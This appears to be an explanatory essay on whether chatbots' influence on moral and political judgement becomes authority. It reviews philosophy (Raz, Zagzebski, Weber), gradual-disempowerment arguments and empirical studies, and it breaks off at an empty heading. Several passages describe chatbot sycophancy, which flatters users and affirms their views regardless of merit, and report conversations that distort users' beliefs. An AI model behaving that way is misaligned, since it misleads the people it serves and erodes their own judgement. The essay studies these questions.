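# Does AI influence on human judgement become lasting moral or political authority?

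## What separates influence from authority

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer moral and political questions as well as factual ones. People ask them whether to report a colleague, how much an adult child owes an ageing parent or which way to vote in a referendum, and the answers can change what people think. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that advice from ChatGPT shifted people's judgements about the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. Writers disagree about what such changes amount to over time. Some expect AI systems to become authorities, sources whose verdicts replace people's own judgement. Others regard them as one more influence among many, and still others argue that some deference to AI could be reasonable.

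A man asks a chatbot whether he should tell his sister that her husband has run up secret debts. The chatbot recommends telling her and gives two reasons, and he tells her. The advice seems to have influenced him, but this doesn't yet show that the chatbot has any authority over him. He may have found the reasons convincing, or he may have already decided and wanted agreement. Or he may have told her because the chatbot recommended it, and would have kept quiet just as readily if it had recommended silence. An observer who sees only that he told her can't know which explanation is correct.

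### Influence, deference and dependence

Influence is any change in someone's judgement that an AI system's output causes, however long the change lasts. Persistence is how much of that change remains when researchers measure the judgement again later, without the AI. They can express it as a retention rate, the share of the immediate effect that remains. If a conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a month later they are still 4 points from where they began, the retention rate is 40 per cent.

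A person defers when she accepts a verdict because of who or what gave it. She does not defer when the reasons offered persuade her, even if she would never have thought of them herself. Single acts of deference are ordinary, such as taking a pharmacist's word on a dose. A source has de facto authority when people regularly follow its verdicts in place of their own judgement, whether or not they should. It has legitimate authority when they have good reason to do so.

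The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) draws a similar distinction for states. A state is a de facto authority if it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule, whether or not it has that right. Writers outside political philosophy often use "legitimate authority" for a state whose citizens accept it as legitimate, which philosophers would call de facto authority. The distinction matters for evidence about AI because a survey can show that people treat a chatbot's verdicts as final, but not that they are right to do so.

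A person depends on an AI when she cannot, or will not, judge as before once it is unavailable. Dependence often accompanies authority but is distinct from it. Someone may rely on a chatbot to list the considerations on each side of a decision, and be at a loss without the list, yet still make every decision herself. Conversely, a patient may follow her doctor's verdicts for years and still be able to weigh the options if the doctor retires.

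How people ask their questions also matters. Oracle use means asking an AI for the verdict on a personal or moral question rather than for considerations or options. It invites deference, though the person can still reject the answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's views and conduct whether or not they deserve it, makes oracle use harder to interpret. If a user hints at the answer she wants and the chatbot supplies it, her compliance looks like deference, but she may only be following her own view.

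### How a directive replaces a person's own reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz considers whether and how "subjecting one's will to that of another" could be justified. His answer, the service conception, holds that authorities earn their standing by serving the people who follow them. On this view, a person weighs ordinary advice alongside other considerations, whereas an authority's directive replaces some of those considerations. Raz calls this replacement preemption.

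In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, a preemptive reason has two parts. The first is a reason to do what a directive requires, whatever the directive's content. The second is a second-order reason, meaning a reason about other reasons, not to act on one's own considerations for or against doing it. A directive can preempt only some of these considerations. For example, a manager's instruction may preempt an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the employee's objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

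Raz also requires directives to rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. He calls this the dependence thesis, though it has nothing to do with dependence on a source. For instance, citizens already have reason to contribute a fair share to common goods, and a tax law gives them an efficient way to do it. A chatbot whose recommendations served its maker's revenue would not meet this requirement, however reliably people followed it.

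The test of legitimacy is what Raz calls the normal justification thesis. A source normally has authority over a person if she would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The same source may therefore have authority over one person but not over her better-informed neighbour, or have authority on pensions but not on friendship.

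One argument for letting the directive replace her reasons, rather than just giving it a lot of weight, is that weighing it against her own judgement can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two options a hundred times. On her own she would choose correctly 70 times and her adviser would do so 90 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 34 cases, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those. If she always follows the adviser, she will be right 90 times. If she overrides the adviser in half of the disagreements because she feels confident, but her confidence is unrelated to who is right, she will be right about 80 times. Her own judgement helps only if she can pick out the seven cases in which she is right and the adviser is wrong. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) recounts Raz's version of this argument, which concerns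 buying and selling shares.

Critics reply that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of the case, and that a person who must decide when to make an exception is back to deliberating. Raz answers that she should override the directive only in clear cases, which she can recognise without reopening every question. He also accepts an independence condition, which limits authority on matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man towards better friendships than he would choose, but it would still be better for him to choose. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani examines and criticises a further condition, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. This condition is demanding for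 a chatbot's user, who would need some way to check the chatbot's record on the kind of question she is asking.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall raises an objection to Raz's test for authority that is closely relevant to AI advice. A client who follows her financial adviser's instructions may do better than she would alone, so the adviser seems to pass the test. But she does not answer to him if she ignores the instructions, and he has no standing to demand that she comply. Raz responds that the power to create duties need not bring a right to rule. He could also treat the instructions as recommendations that bind only someone who wants the money. Either way, most chatbots are in the adviser's position. David Enoch's account would exclude some chatbots from commanding at all, because it requires an authority to intend to give its addressee a reason and to intend that the addressee recognise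 this. Any authority a chatbot has is therefore more likely to concern what people believe they should do than what they are ordered to do.

### Authority over belief

Zagzebski extends Raz's account to belief. If I take someone as an authority on a question, her believing something becomes my reason for believing it and replaces my other reasons. I am justified in this if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. On Zagzebski's second test, the belief must be more likely to survive my later reflection. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in which Zagzebski developed the theory, Baril sets out a companion condition, content-independence: had the authority believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. Researchers can test for this by reversing the advice at random and seeing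 whether people's judgments reverse with it. For the result to show deference rather than persuasion, the reasons attached to the advice must be equally good, or equally absent, in both versions.

On this theory an authority need not be a person. Zagzebski counts satellite navigation systems, because a driver can sensibly follow the device's route instead of working out her own. She agrees with a critic, Benjamin McMyler, that human authority is stronger because it involves trust between two parties, in which one submits to the other, and that such devices lack this. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems might qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" if authority depends on superior position and reliability and doesn't require beliefs or an intention to communicate. Lange formulates AI Preemptionism, the view that a user should let such a system's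 output replace her own reasons within the domain where it is reliable. The examples include medical diagnosis and financial risk. Moral questions are a harder case, because there is seldom an agreed record of right answers for measuring anyone's reliability, and philosophers have further objections to taking moral beliefs on trust. Zagzebski defends moral belief on authority, but holds that nobody can acquire moral understanding through testimony alone.

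Zagzebski's exchanges with critics also expose two difficulties in detecting preemption. Arnon Keren points out that people can suspend judgement instead of agreeing or disagreeing. A user who becomes unsure after a chatbot gives an unwelcome verdict has partly changed her mind without deferring, but a simple before-and-after scale would record the same movement if she had deferred. Trent Dougherty doubts that people can set their own reasons aside at all, and Zagzebski concedes that the psychology "deserves close investigation".

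### Recognised standing

Raz and Zagzebski ask when people ought to follow a source, whereas the sociologist Max Weber asked when they actually do and what keeps them doing so. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source. To obey, for Weber, is to act on a command because it is a command, regardless of what one thinks of its merits. He expressly excluded influence that comes from some kind of superiority, such as skill in discussion, so a chatbot would not have authority merely because it won every argument.

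Habit, affection and self-interest can produce obedience, but Weber thought them too unreliable to sustain it without a belief in legitimacy. He distinguished three grounds for that belief: legal rules, long tradition, and charisma, meaning devotion to a person with exceptional qualities. Charismatic authority exists only as long as followers recognise it, and it is likely to disappear if it stops benefiting them. A chatbot with no office and little history might seem closest to the charismatic type, though Weber was writing about prophets and war leaders. Legal authority would become relevant if an employer or a statute required people to act on a system's output. Weber also warned that the transitions are gradual and that it is often impossible to draw sharp lines in practice.

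His emphasis on groups helps separate moral from political authority. Moral authority is authority over what is right, and a source can have it over one person in private. Political authority is authority over what binds a group, including the members who disagree. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour binds even a driver who is sure that 70 would be safe. For Raz, the ability to coordinate people is a major source of political legitimacy. Raz's critics argue that rulers also need a special bond with those they rule, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority.

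A chatbot that a million voters consult before an election might have de facto authority over their political opinions without having political authority. It would gain political authority if the group, or officials acting for it, treated its output as settling what everyone must do.

### Six marks of authority

These accounts point to six observable signs, or marks, of authority. Each of them can have a more innocent cause.

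| Mark | What a researcher would have to observe | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The person's judgement remains shifted weeks or months later, with no AI at hand | A good argument that she has made her own |
| Spread to new questions | She adopts the system's verdicts on questions that earlier conversations never touched | A principle she learned once and now applies herself |
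| Preemption | She follows the verdict against her own prior reasons, and follows the opposite verdict when researchers reverse it | Indifference to the question, or no prior view |
| Repeated return to the source | Usage records show her coming back unprompted for verdicts on the same kind of question | Convenience, or a wish for company or approval |
| Loss on withdrawal | Without the AI she judges less well than before, or declines to judge | Tiredness, or a harder set of questions |
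| Recognition by others | Other people or institutions accept the system's verdict as settling a matter, and expect those who depart from it to explain themselves | A formal rule that staff ignore in practice |

The six marks are not equally important. Preemption is closest to what authority means, and repeated return makes deference regular enough to become de facto authority. Loss on withdrawal is evidence of dependence. Recognition by others matters most for political authority, which cannot exist only in one person's mind. Persistence is the easiest mark to measure, but it is weak evidence of authority, as two invented cases show.

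Amina opposes assisted dying. One evening she argues about it with a chatbot, which compares refusing a ventilator with asking for a lethal drug. She cannot find a difference that satisfies her, and she changes her mind. A year later she still holds the new view, can explain the comparison in her own words and can name the objection that troubles her most. She may even have applied the argument to other medical questions, but she has not asked a chatbot about ethics since. The chatbot has had a lasting influence on her without gaining authority, because she would have no reason to change her view if she learned that the argument had come from a newspaper column.

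Daniel runs a restaurant and consults a chatbot every day. He asks whether to dock a late waiter's pay, whether a rude customer deserves a refund and whether to forgive his brother, and he does what it recommends. On Tuesday it recommends leniency towards the waiter, and on Thursday, when he describes the same conduct slightly differently, it recommends a fine. Daniel follows both recommendations. When a friend asks him what lateness deserves, he says he would have to check. He has no settled view for the chatbot to change, and a questionnaire about lateness would find no lasting shift. Yet his behaviour fits Weber's definition of obedience well, and it shows preemption, repeated return and loss on withdrawal. The chatbot has authority over him without any lasting change in his attitudes.

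An experiment that measures attitudes again after two weeks therefore tests one of the six marks. It could find a strong effect even if everyone in it were like Amina, and an effect near zero even if everyone were like Daniel. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to vary the source and direction of the advice, track whether people come back to the system, and at some point take it away.

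In a preregistered experiment, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they cannot later choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. A control group consists of participants who do not receive the AI's advice, and their answers show how much opinion would have moved anyway. Cohen's d measures the size of an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If people who spoke to a chatbot average 56 on a scale, the control group averages 50 and the spread is 20, then d is 0.3. That result could arise because nearly everyone found an argument mildly persuasive, or because a minority dropped their own view and adopted the chatbot's.

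## The case that influence grows into authority

Daniel, the restaurant owner who does whatever his chatbot recommends, probably didn't start out that way. People who expect AI systems to become authorities think he began much as Amina did, with one hard question and a sensible answer. The chatbot was free and available at midnight, and following its advice felt good and usually worked out. Each time he relied on it, he got less practice at judging for himself and talked less with friends about such things, so he turned to the chatbot sooner when the next problem arose. On this view, repetition is enough to give a chatbot authority, even if it isn't unusually persuasive and nobody wants control over Daniel.

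### What each step requires

The claim about access is the easiest to defend. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, point out that past oracles were hard to reach and gave ambiguous answers, whereas chatbots are always accessible and specific. Access matters here only if people ask AI moral questions, and some do. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari recount in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that Ask Delphi, a website that gave moral verdicts, received 3 million queries in a few weeks in 2021, though many of those visitors may only have been playing with it.

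There is also some evidence that people enjoy this kind of advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. It is much harder to tell whether moral advice works than whether driving directions do, because a woman who drops a friend on a chatbot's advice never learns how the friendship would have gone. This doesn't defeat the argument, which only requires that the advice seem to work. Sycophancy is a stronger objection, because Daniel may only be coming back for approval.

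The claim that people then practise judging less is the weakest. It requires chatbots to replace thinking and conversation that would otherwise have happened, and moral judgement to fade without use. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on chatbots causes deskilling and changes how people deal with one another. But a chatbot may also prompt deliberation that would not otherwise have happened, and people often use moral judgement without a chatbot. Daniel still has to decide whether to apologise while a customer is shouting at him, whereas a driver who uses satellite navigation on every trip can avoid reading maps altogether.

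Daniel will take his next question to the AI sooner only if his lost practice makes him less willing to judge alone and nothing else, such as bad advice or a friend who laughs at him for asking, holds him back. This also depends on him asking for verdicts, not only for considerations to weigh.

Even if all of this is true, the loop can level off. Suppose a woman starts by asking a chatbot ten moral questions a month, and each increase leads to another half as large. She adds five questions, then two or three, and settles at 20 a month. If each increase were instead 1.2 times as large as the last, she would keep asking more until she decided no moral question alone. A self-reinforcing habit therefore ends in authority only if the reinforcement is strong enough, and the four steps don't establish how strong it is.

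### Institutions that stop needing people's judgement

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them reasonably content, as does a company that needs staff. People therefore have some influence over institutions even when nobody asks for their opinion. If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people have fewer ways to make them. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises where this would lead: people would lose their part in economic decisions, AI-generated content would redirect culture, and the state would work effectively without mechanisms for democratic participation, all without any AI system having to seize power.

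*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions come to regard human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. The people who used to decide keep their votes and formal authority, but they lose the ability to judge for themselves and so can't contest what the systems decide. Imagine a benefits office that replaces 200 caseworkers with software and 20 supervisors. The supervisors are allowed to overrule the software, but after ten years none of them has ever assessed a claim from scratch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes asking whether an organisation could reverse such delegation in practice, and treats a nominal right to withdraw as insufficient. It also argues that the outcome isn't inevitable, because organisations can keep experts on staff, maintain independent fallback systems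 and practise reversing the delegation.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition might connect Daniel's habits to this larger process. People will probably compete with others who use AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If teams using assistants work faster, competition will reward them even when their output no longer reflects what their human members value. A growing share of important work will then come from people who have stopped consulting their own values.

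Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the trend. Their scenario leaves out organised opposition and reactance, the tendency to resist something because it feels imposed, so society moves towards disaster with little resistance. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economic forces would also counter the trend, because people who keep their wealth will still determine which cultural products succeed, and those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, which should warn others. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI systems that share people's aims could increase people's effective control.

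A reply, *Also very rough response*, asks why formal power should keep producing real power, and points out that much is done in the United Kingdom in the name of a king who doesn't decide it. The example shows that formal power can outlast real power. But British monarchs lost their real power over centuries of open conflict, to parliaments and ministers who wanted it. This looks more like the contested history that Jedlička expects than a quiet drift.

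Kulveit and colleagues' argument also explains how people lose power better than how AI gains authority. A supervisor in the benefits office may think the software is wrong about half the claims and say so every week. If nobody acts on her objections, she has lost influence even though she still judges the claims for herself. The software could have political authority over who gets paid even if no employee privately defers to it.

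### Authority from opacity

Neither loop explains why people would regard a chatbot as a proper source of moral verdicts in the first place. Keane and Tewari argue that people see chatbots as having authority partly because nobody, including the designers, can follow how they reach their answers. They compare chatbots with oracles and divination. A user of the Ram Shalaka, an oracle based on a 16th-century Hindu scripture, puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure picks out a verse that is supposed to answer the user's question. In Christian bibliomancy, the person opens the Bible at random. The passage seems disinterested because no human chose it, and its source seems to lie beyond human limits because nobody can explain the connection between the question and the passage.

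Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, wouldn't remove this effect. Financiarul's *De ce poate fi privit ChatGPT ca o autoritate*, a Romanian summary of the article, relays the point that each calculation is simple, but there are so many that the whole is almost impossible to understand. Keane had made a related argument in an interview, the University of Michigan's *Are you there AI? It's me, God* (2023). A search engine shows many sources, which at least implies that there may be more than one answer, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer without showing where it came from.

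Keane and Tewari's examples all draw on something people already revere. The Ram Shalaka selects verses from a scripture, bibliomancy uses the Bible, and the priestess at Delphi spoke for Apollo. If the same grid picked out lines from a telephone directory, it would be just as opaque, but nobody would use it to arrange a marriage. Opacity may strengthen existing reverence, but these cases don't show that it can create any. It can also produce distrust, as when a bank refuses a loan without explanation. And an opaque source doesn't have to deliver verdicts. Religion News Service's *How tarot readers are using AI* (2026) describes tarot as a possible aid to self-reflection, and people could use a chatbot in the same way.

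Chatbots also differ from oracles in giving reasons. Daniel can't inspect the calculations that produced a recommendation to fine the waiter, but he can read the argument for it and find it poor. The comparison with oracles is also hard to reconcile with the claim that following the advice feels good. An oracle impresses people because it seems indifferent to what they want, but a sycophantic chatbot flatters them. The two arguments are compatible only if users don't notice the flattery, which is possible but is a further assumption.

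### Models that learn from the people they taught

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a feedback loop between AI models and their users. A model learns from what people write and prefer. People adopt some of the views in its answers, and developers then train the next model on what those people write and prefer. Users treat the new model's answer as an independent opinion, although it partly repeats their own earlier ones. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident without having learned anything. Lock-in is the state in which one set of beliefs is dominant and persistent and the alternatives have almost disappeared.

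Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of users who never talk to one another. Each user privately gathers imperfect evidence about an unknown quantity. The adviser discounts each user's stated confidence by some factor, and each user discounts the adviser's. A factor of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by both factors. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth, and if it is more than 1, nobody does. With 100 users and factors of 0.08, the product is 0.64 and the errors die out. With factors of 0.12, it is 1.44 and the group becomes certain of something false. Adding users doesn't necessarily push the product past 1, because people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows.

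This threshold affects a population in the same way that the size of each increase affected the woman with her monthly questions. The users in the model never decide to defer. They always weigh the adviser's opinion against their own evidence, but its confidence keeps growing as the same opinions circulate, until their own evidence hardly affects their conclusions. The result would look like preemption to an observer, even though the users had been weighing reasons throughout.

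Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all their opinions and sent everyone a summary, and they updated their opinions. On every topic, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Its average opinion on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for instance, moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. But the researchers gave the simulated people no new evidence, and told them to consult the authority and how far to trust it, so the simulation can't show how a source acquires authority, only what could happen once it has it.

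The usage data come from WildChat, a record of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. They also looked for abrupt changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and on their main measure diversity turned downwards at all three switches. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

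Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The messages show what people typed, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who finds that a chatbot drafts sermons well will send it less varied messages without having changed her mind. The paper also lists forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and model abilities that don't come from human opinion, but leaves open how strong they are.

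### A few advisers for hundreds of millions of people

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users in 2025 for ChatGPT alone. If a hundred people ask a hundred different friends how much they owe an ageing parent, the friends' mistakes will differ and partly cancel out, but if they all ask the same model, they may all err in the same direction. Social media feeds adapt to each user, but Qiu and colleagues observe that developers still mostly train language models on the preferences of all users together, which would produce one large echo chamber instead of many small ones.

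The philosopher Carissa Véliz warns of a monoculture in her book *Prophecy*. As LiFO's *Τa chatbot δεν λένε την αλήθεια. Απλώς τη μαντεύουν* reports, she argues that models built on statistical likelihood tend towards the average, so language and recommendations become more alike. She also says predictions can fulfil themselves. If many employers use similar software and it rates a man as unemployable, he may never find work, and the rating will look accurate. A widely used system could gain authority this way, by building up a record of success that it had partly caused and that people would then cite as a reason to trust it.

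However, many people can receive the same advice without obeying it, just as millions can read the same editorial without treating it as final. If one in a hundred of those 800 million users changed their minds about a referendum in the same direction after asking ChatGPT, those 8 million people could decide the vote. Yet they might all be like Amina, persuaded by an argument that they then adopted as their own. Concentration makes influence more consequential, as it would authority, but it gives no individual a reason to stop judging for herself.

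### What the view predicts

If influence grows into authority, a long-term user should turn to a chatbot earlier in her moral deliberation than she did in her first months, and ask it more often for a verdict. If researchers reversed the advice at random, her judgement should also follow it more closely than it did when she was new. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary influence would expect experience to make little difference, or to make her better at spotting bad advice. Growing use of chatbots for moral questions wouldn't confirm that influence becomes authority, since people also use a tool more when it improves or when their friends recommend it.

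The view also differs from the claim that deference to AI is justified. Justified deference should rise or fall with how reliable the system has proved on each kind of question. If the loop is real, deference should spread from questions whose answers the user can check, such as whether a contract allows a late fee, to ones she can't check, such as whether to forgive her brother. A serious and visible mistake should reduce her deference only for a while, because by then she would have fewer people to ask and less confidence in deciding alone.

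## The case that it remains ordinary influence

On the deflationary view, most people who change their minds after talking to a chatbot are like Amina, who kept the argument and no longer needed the chatbot. Daniel is a rare case, and without chatbots he might have relied just as heavily on an older brother or a horoscope. Defenders of this view can accept that AI changes many judgements, some of them for years, and deny only that people stop judging for themselves.

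### Persuasion by argument

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a man who wants an expensive mountain bike. A friend who knows nothing about his taste in bikes points out that he only wants to cycle five flat miles to work, and he decides not to buy it. Deflationists think most persuasive conversations with chatbots work like this.

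The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks argument is the most powerful way to change minds. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described experiments with logical and mathematical problems that have a tempting wrong answer. People feel sure of that answer, yet they give it up quite easily when someone shows them a good argument. Mercier also said that people mostly ignore messages they disagree with when they can't argue with the sender, but respond sensibly to friends and colleagues. Users can argue with a chatbot, so his account suggests it would persuade better than a leaflet, whether or not it has any authority. However, the experiments used problems with provably correct answers, and a moral argument can be attractive but wrong.

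There is some evidence that AI's moral advice is good enough to persuade on its merits. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas with those of the New York Times's ethics columnist. Their 187 participants, who included academics and clergy, didn't know the source and found the two about equally useful. When they had to choose, 57 per cent preferred the AI's advice. In a dissertation by Wolff, people made a moral decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. They often changed their decision when the advice opposed it, especially if they found the advice helpful. This fits the view that AI's influence remains ordinary, although people who have just followed advice have a motive to call it helpful.

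### How people check what others tell them

Psychologists call the mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation epistemic vigilance. *Epistemic Vigilance*, the paper that set out the idea, argues that people depend so heavily on communication that they must have ways to keep it worthwhile despite the risk of error and deceit. Mercier gives an evolutionary reason: if listening usually harmed the listener, animals would evolve to stop listening, so communication survives only where receivers can rely on it. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs can take this as a sign of fitness because a sick or injured gazelle can't do it. Mercier believes people's main mistake today is rejecting good information rather than accepting bad information. People who refuse vaccines, for instance, have usually heard the accurate account and dismissed it.

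If this is right, a chatbot that keeps giving bad advice should lose its influence. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford makes this reply to those who fear that AI will flood the world with invented facts. He objects that they assume people will keep trusting the models even as the models become less reliable.

People also check the advice itself. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, participants found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. People who judge advice this way will reject what is absurd but accept whatever fits their existing views. This gives them little protection against sycophancy, because a chatbot that tells Daniel what he already half believes will seem plausible to him.

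### Competing advisers and earlier alarms

A chatbot also competes with other advisers. A woman deciding whether to take in her father-in-law may ask ChatGPT, but her husband, her sister and her priest will have opinions too. They will remain in her life after she closes the app, and they can make it harder if she ignores them. Zheng et al. (2026) predicted in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that religious people would be more open to AI advice, partly because of what religion teaches and the habits of mind it fosters. If a habit of consulting others explains this openness, many of those most willing to ask a chatbot will have plenty of other advisers.

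She could also ask a rival model. But if developers train their models on much the same text, the models may agree because they share the same mistakes, so a second chatbot may be a weaker check than a second friend. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice* (2026), Terwiesch suggests asking a single system how a liberal, a conservative and the pope would each handle the dilemma. That would give her considerations to weigh instead of a verdict, but only if she asked for them.

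Deflationists also point to earlier fears that the public is easily swayed. According to Mercier, opponents of popular rule have called ordinary people gullible since ancient Greece, and some on the left later used the same idea to explain why workers didn't revolt. He argues that preachers, politicians and advertisers have rarely changed public opinion much, and field experiments on political advertising and canvassing have mostly found small effects. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this reasoning to generative AI, arguing that people already have access to far more false content than they consume, so adding more need not increase false belief.

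In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but remained under human control. They expect AI to spread slowly through important work because organisations must first change how they operate. That would give institutions time to notice bad advice and people time to disregard it, as some American judges did when they came to rely less on algorithmic risk scores.

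The record of earlier media is less reassuring than it looks. Mercier himself argues that broadcasts persuade poorly because the audience can't argue with them. Chatbots combine conversation with a mass audience, so we can infer little about them from the weakness of broadcasts. A deflationist can answer that conversation makes people easier to persuade but not more obedient. That may be true, but the history of television can't establish how people respond to chatbots.

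### Aversion to machines in moral matters

There is more direct evidence that people resist moral authority in machines. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making moral decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray explored three remedies, including limiting the machine to an advisory role. Some showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. The studies predate ChatGPT and mainly concern machines that decide, whereas a chatbot usually advises.

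Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested how people respond to moral advice from humans and AI in four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 participants considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing the other people hiding in a cellar. They gave their own opinion and then read an adviser's recommendation with a short justification. Some participants believed the adviser was human and others believed it was an AI, but the advice was the same. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would have placed more blame on someone who followed its advice. A second study with 1,030 people found the same pattern, and included milder dilemmas such as whether to give money to a malaria charity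 or towards a guide dog for a local child.

Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human adviser. Participants also expected AI to be utilitarian, meaning that it would favour whatever does the most good overall. They particularly distrusted advisers, human or artificial, who recommended killing one person to save others. In the last study, 48.5 per cent of the 377 participants picked the adviser who always recommended the killing as most likely to be an AI.

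The result about blame is the most informative about authority. When others recognise an authority, following it usually gives a person some excuse, as when a nurse follows a doctor's orders. Here, following the AI made people look worse. But participants tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale, and Myers and Everett didn't test whether anyone would use such an adviser when given a real choice.

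Later work suggests that the aversion depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, 72 per cent of those who saw only a dilemma said they wouldn't prefer advice from an AI. The figure was 53 per cent among those who read advice from both a human and an AI and knew which was which, and 46 per cent among those who read both but didn't know. Reading the advice therefore made more difference than hiding its source. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people facing high-stakes dilemmas credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when its advice was utilitarian. This fits poorly with the distrust that Myers and Everett found. If people resist AI only until they read its advice, or until it sounds competent,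 their resistance won't prevent it from gaining authority.

### Following advice from a source one distrusts

How much people say they trust AI advisers is also a poor guide to how much the advice influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants trusted human advisers more but still moved their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. Landes and colleagues asked 189 people in the United Kingdom to consider everyday dilemmas, such as whether to skip a birthday party for a concert. Participants rated a philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the same advice moved their judgements about equally whether they thought the philosopher or ChatGPT had written it.

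Landes and colleagues then tested vigilance directly by letting 490 people question AdviceAI, a chatbot instructed to be either useful or useless. The useless version told someone with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from -50 to 50, participants rated the quality of its advice at about -33, compared with 38 for the useful version. Everyone then read sensible advice from AdviceAI on a dilemma they had already judged. The advice changed answers by about the same amount in both groups, although those who had seen the useless version said they were less willing to follow it.

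A third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons the AI gave for its advice. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, and gave sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points towards keeping the promise, on a 100-point scale. Sensible reasons persuaded people no better than a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a verdict if it "seems good enough". They note that Krügel and colleagues (2026) also found that adding a justification made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others.

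This is awkward for the claim that chatbots persuade through argument, but deflationists have two replies. First, the version without reasons reminded people of the extra $100, and they may have weighed the money again for themselves. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that reread the dilemma without a recommendation. Second, the effect was small, and the typical participant still disagreed with the chatbot. Among people who saw sensible reasons or none, the average answer moved from about 25 to about 17 on a scale where 0 was neutral and 50 was full support for the unselfish option.

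However, the average would have fallen by the same 8 points if one person in nine had moved from 25 to -50 and everyone else had ignored the advice, and only individual answers can rule this out.

### Moral questions and daily conversation

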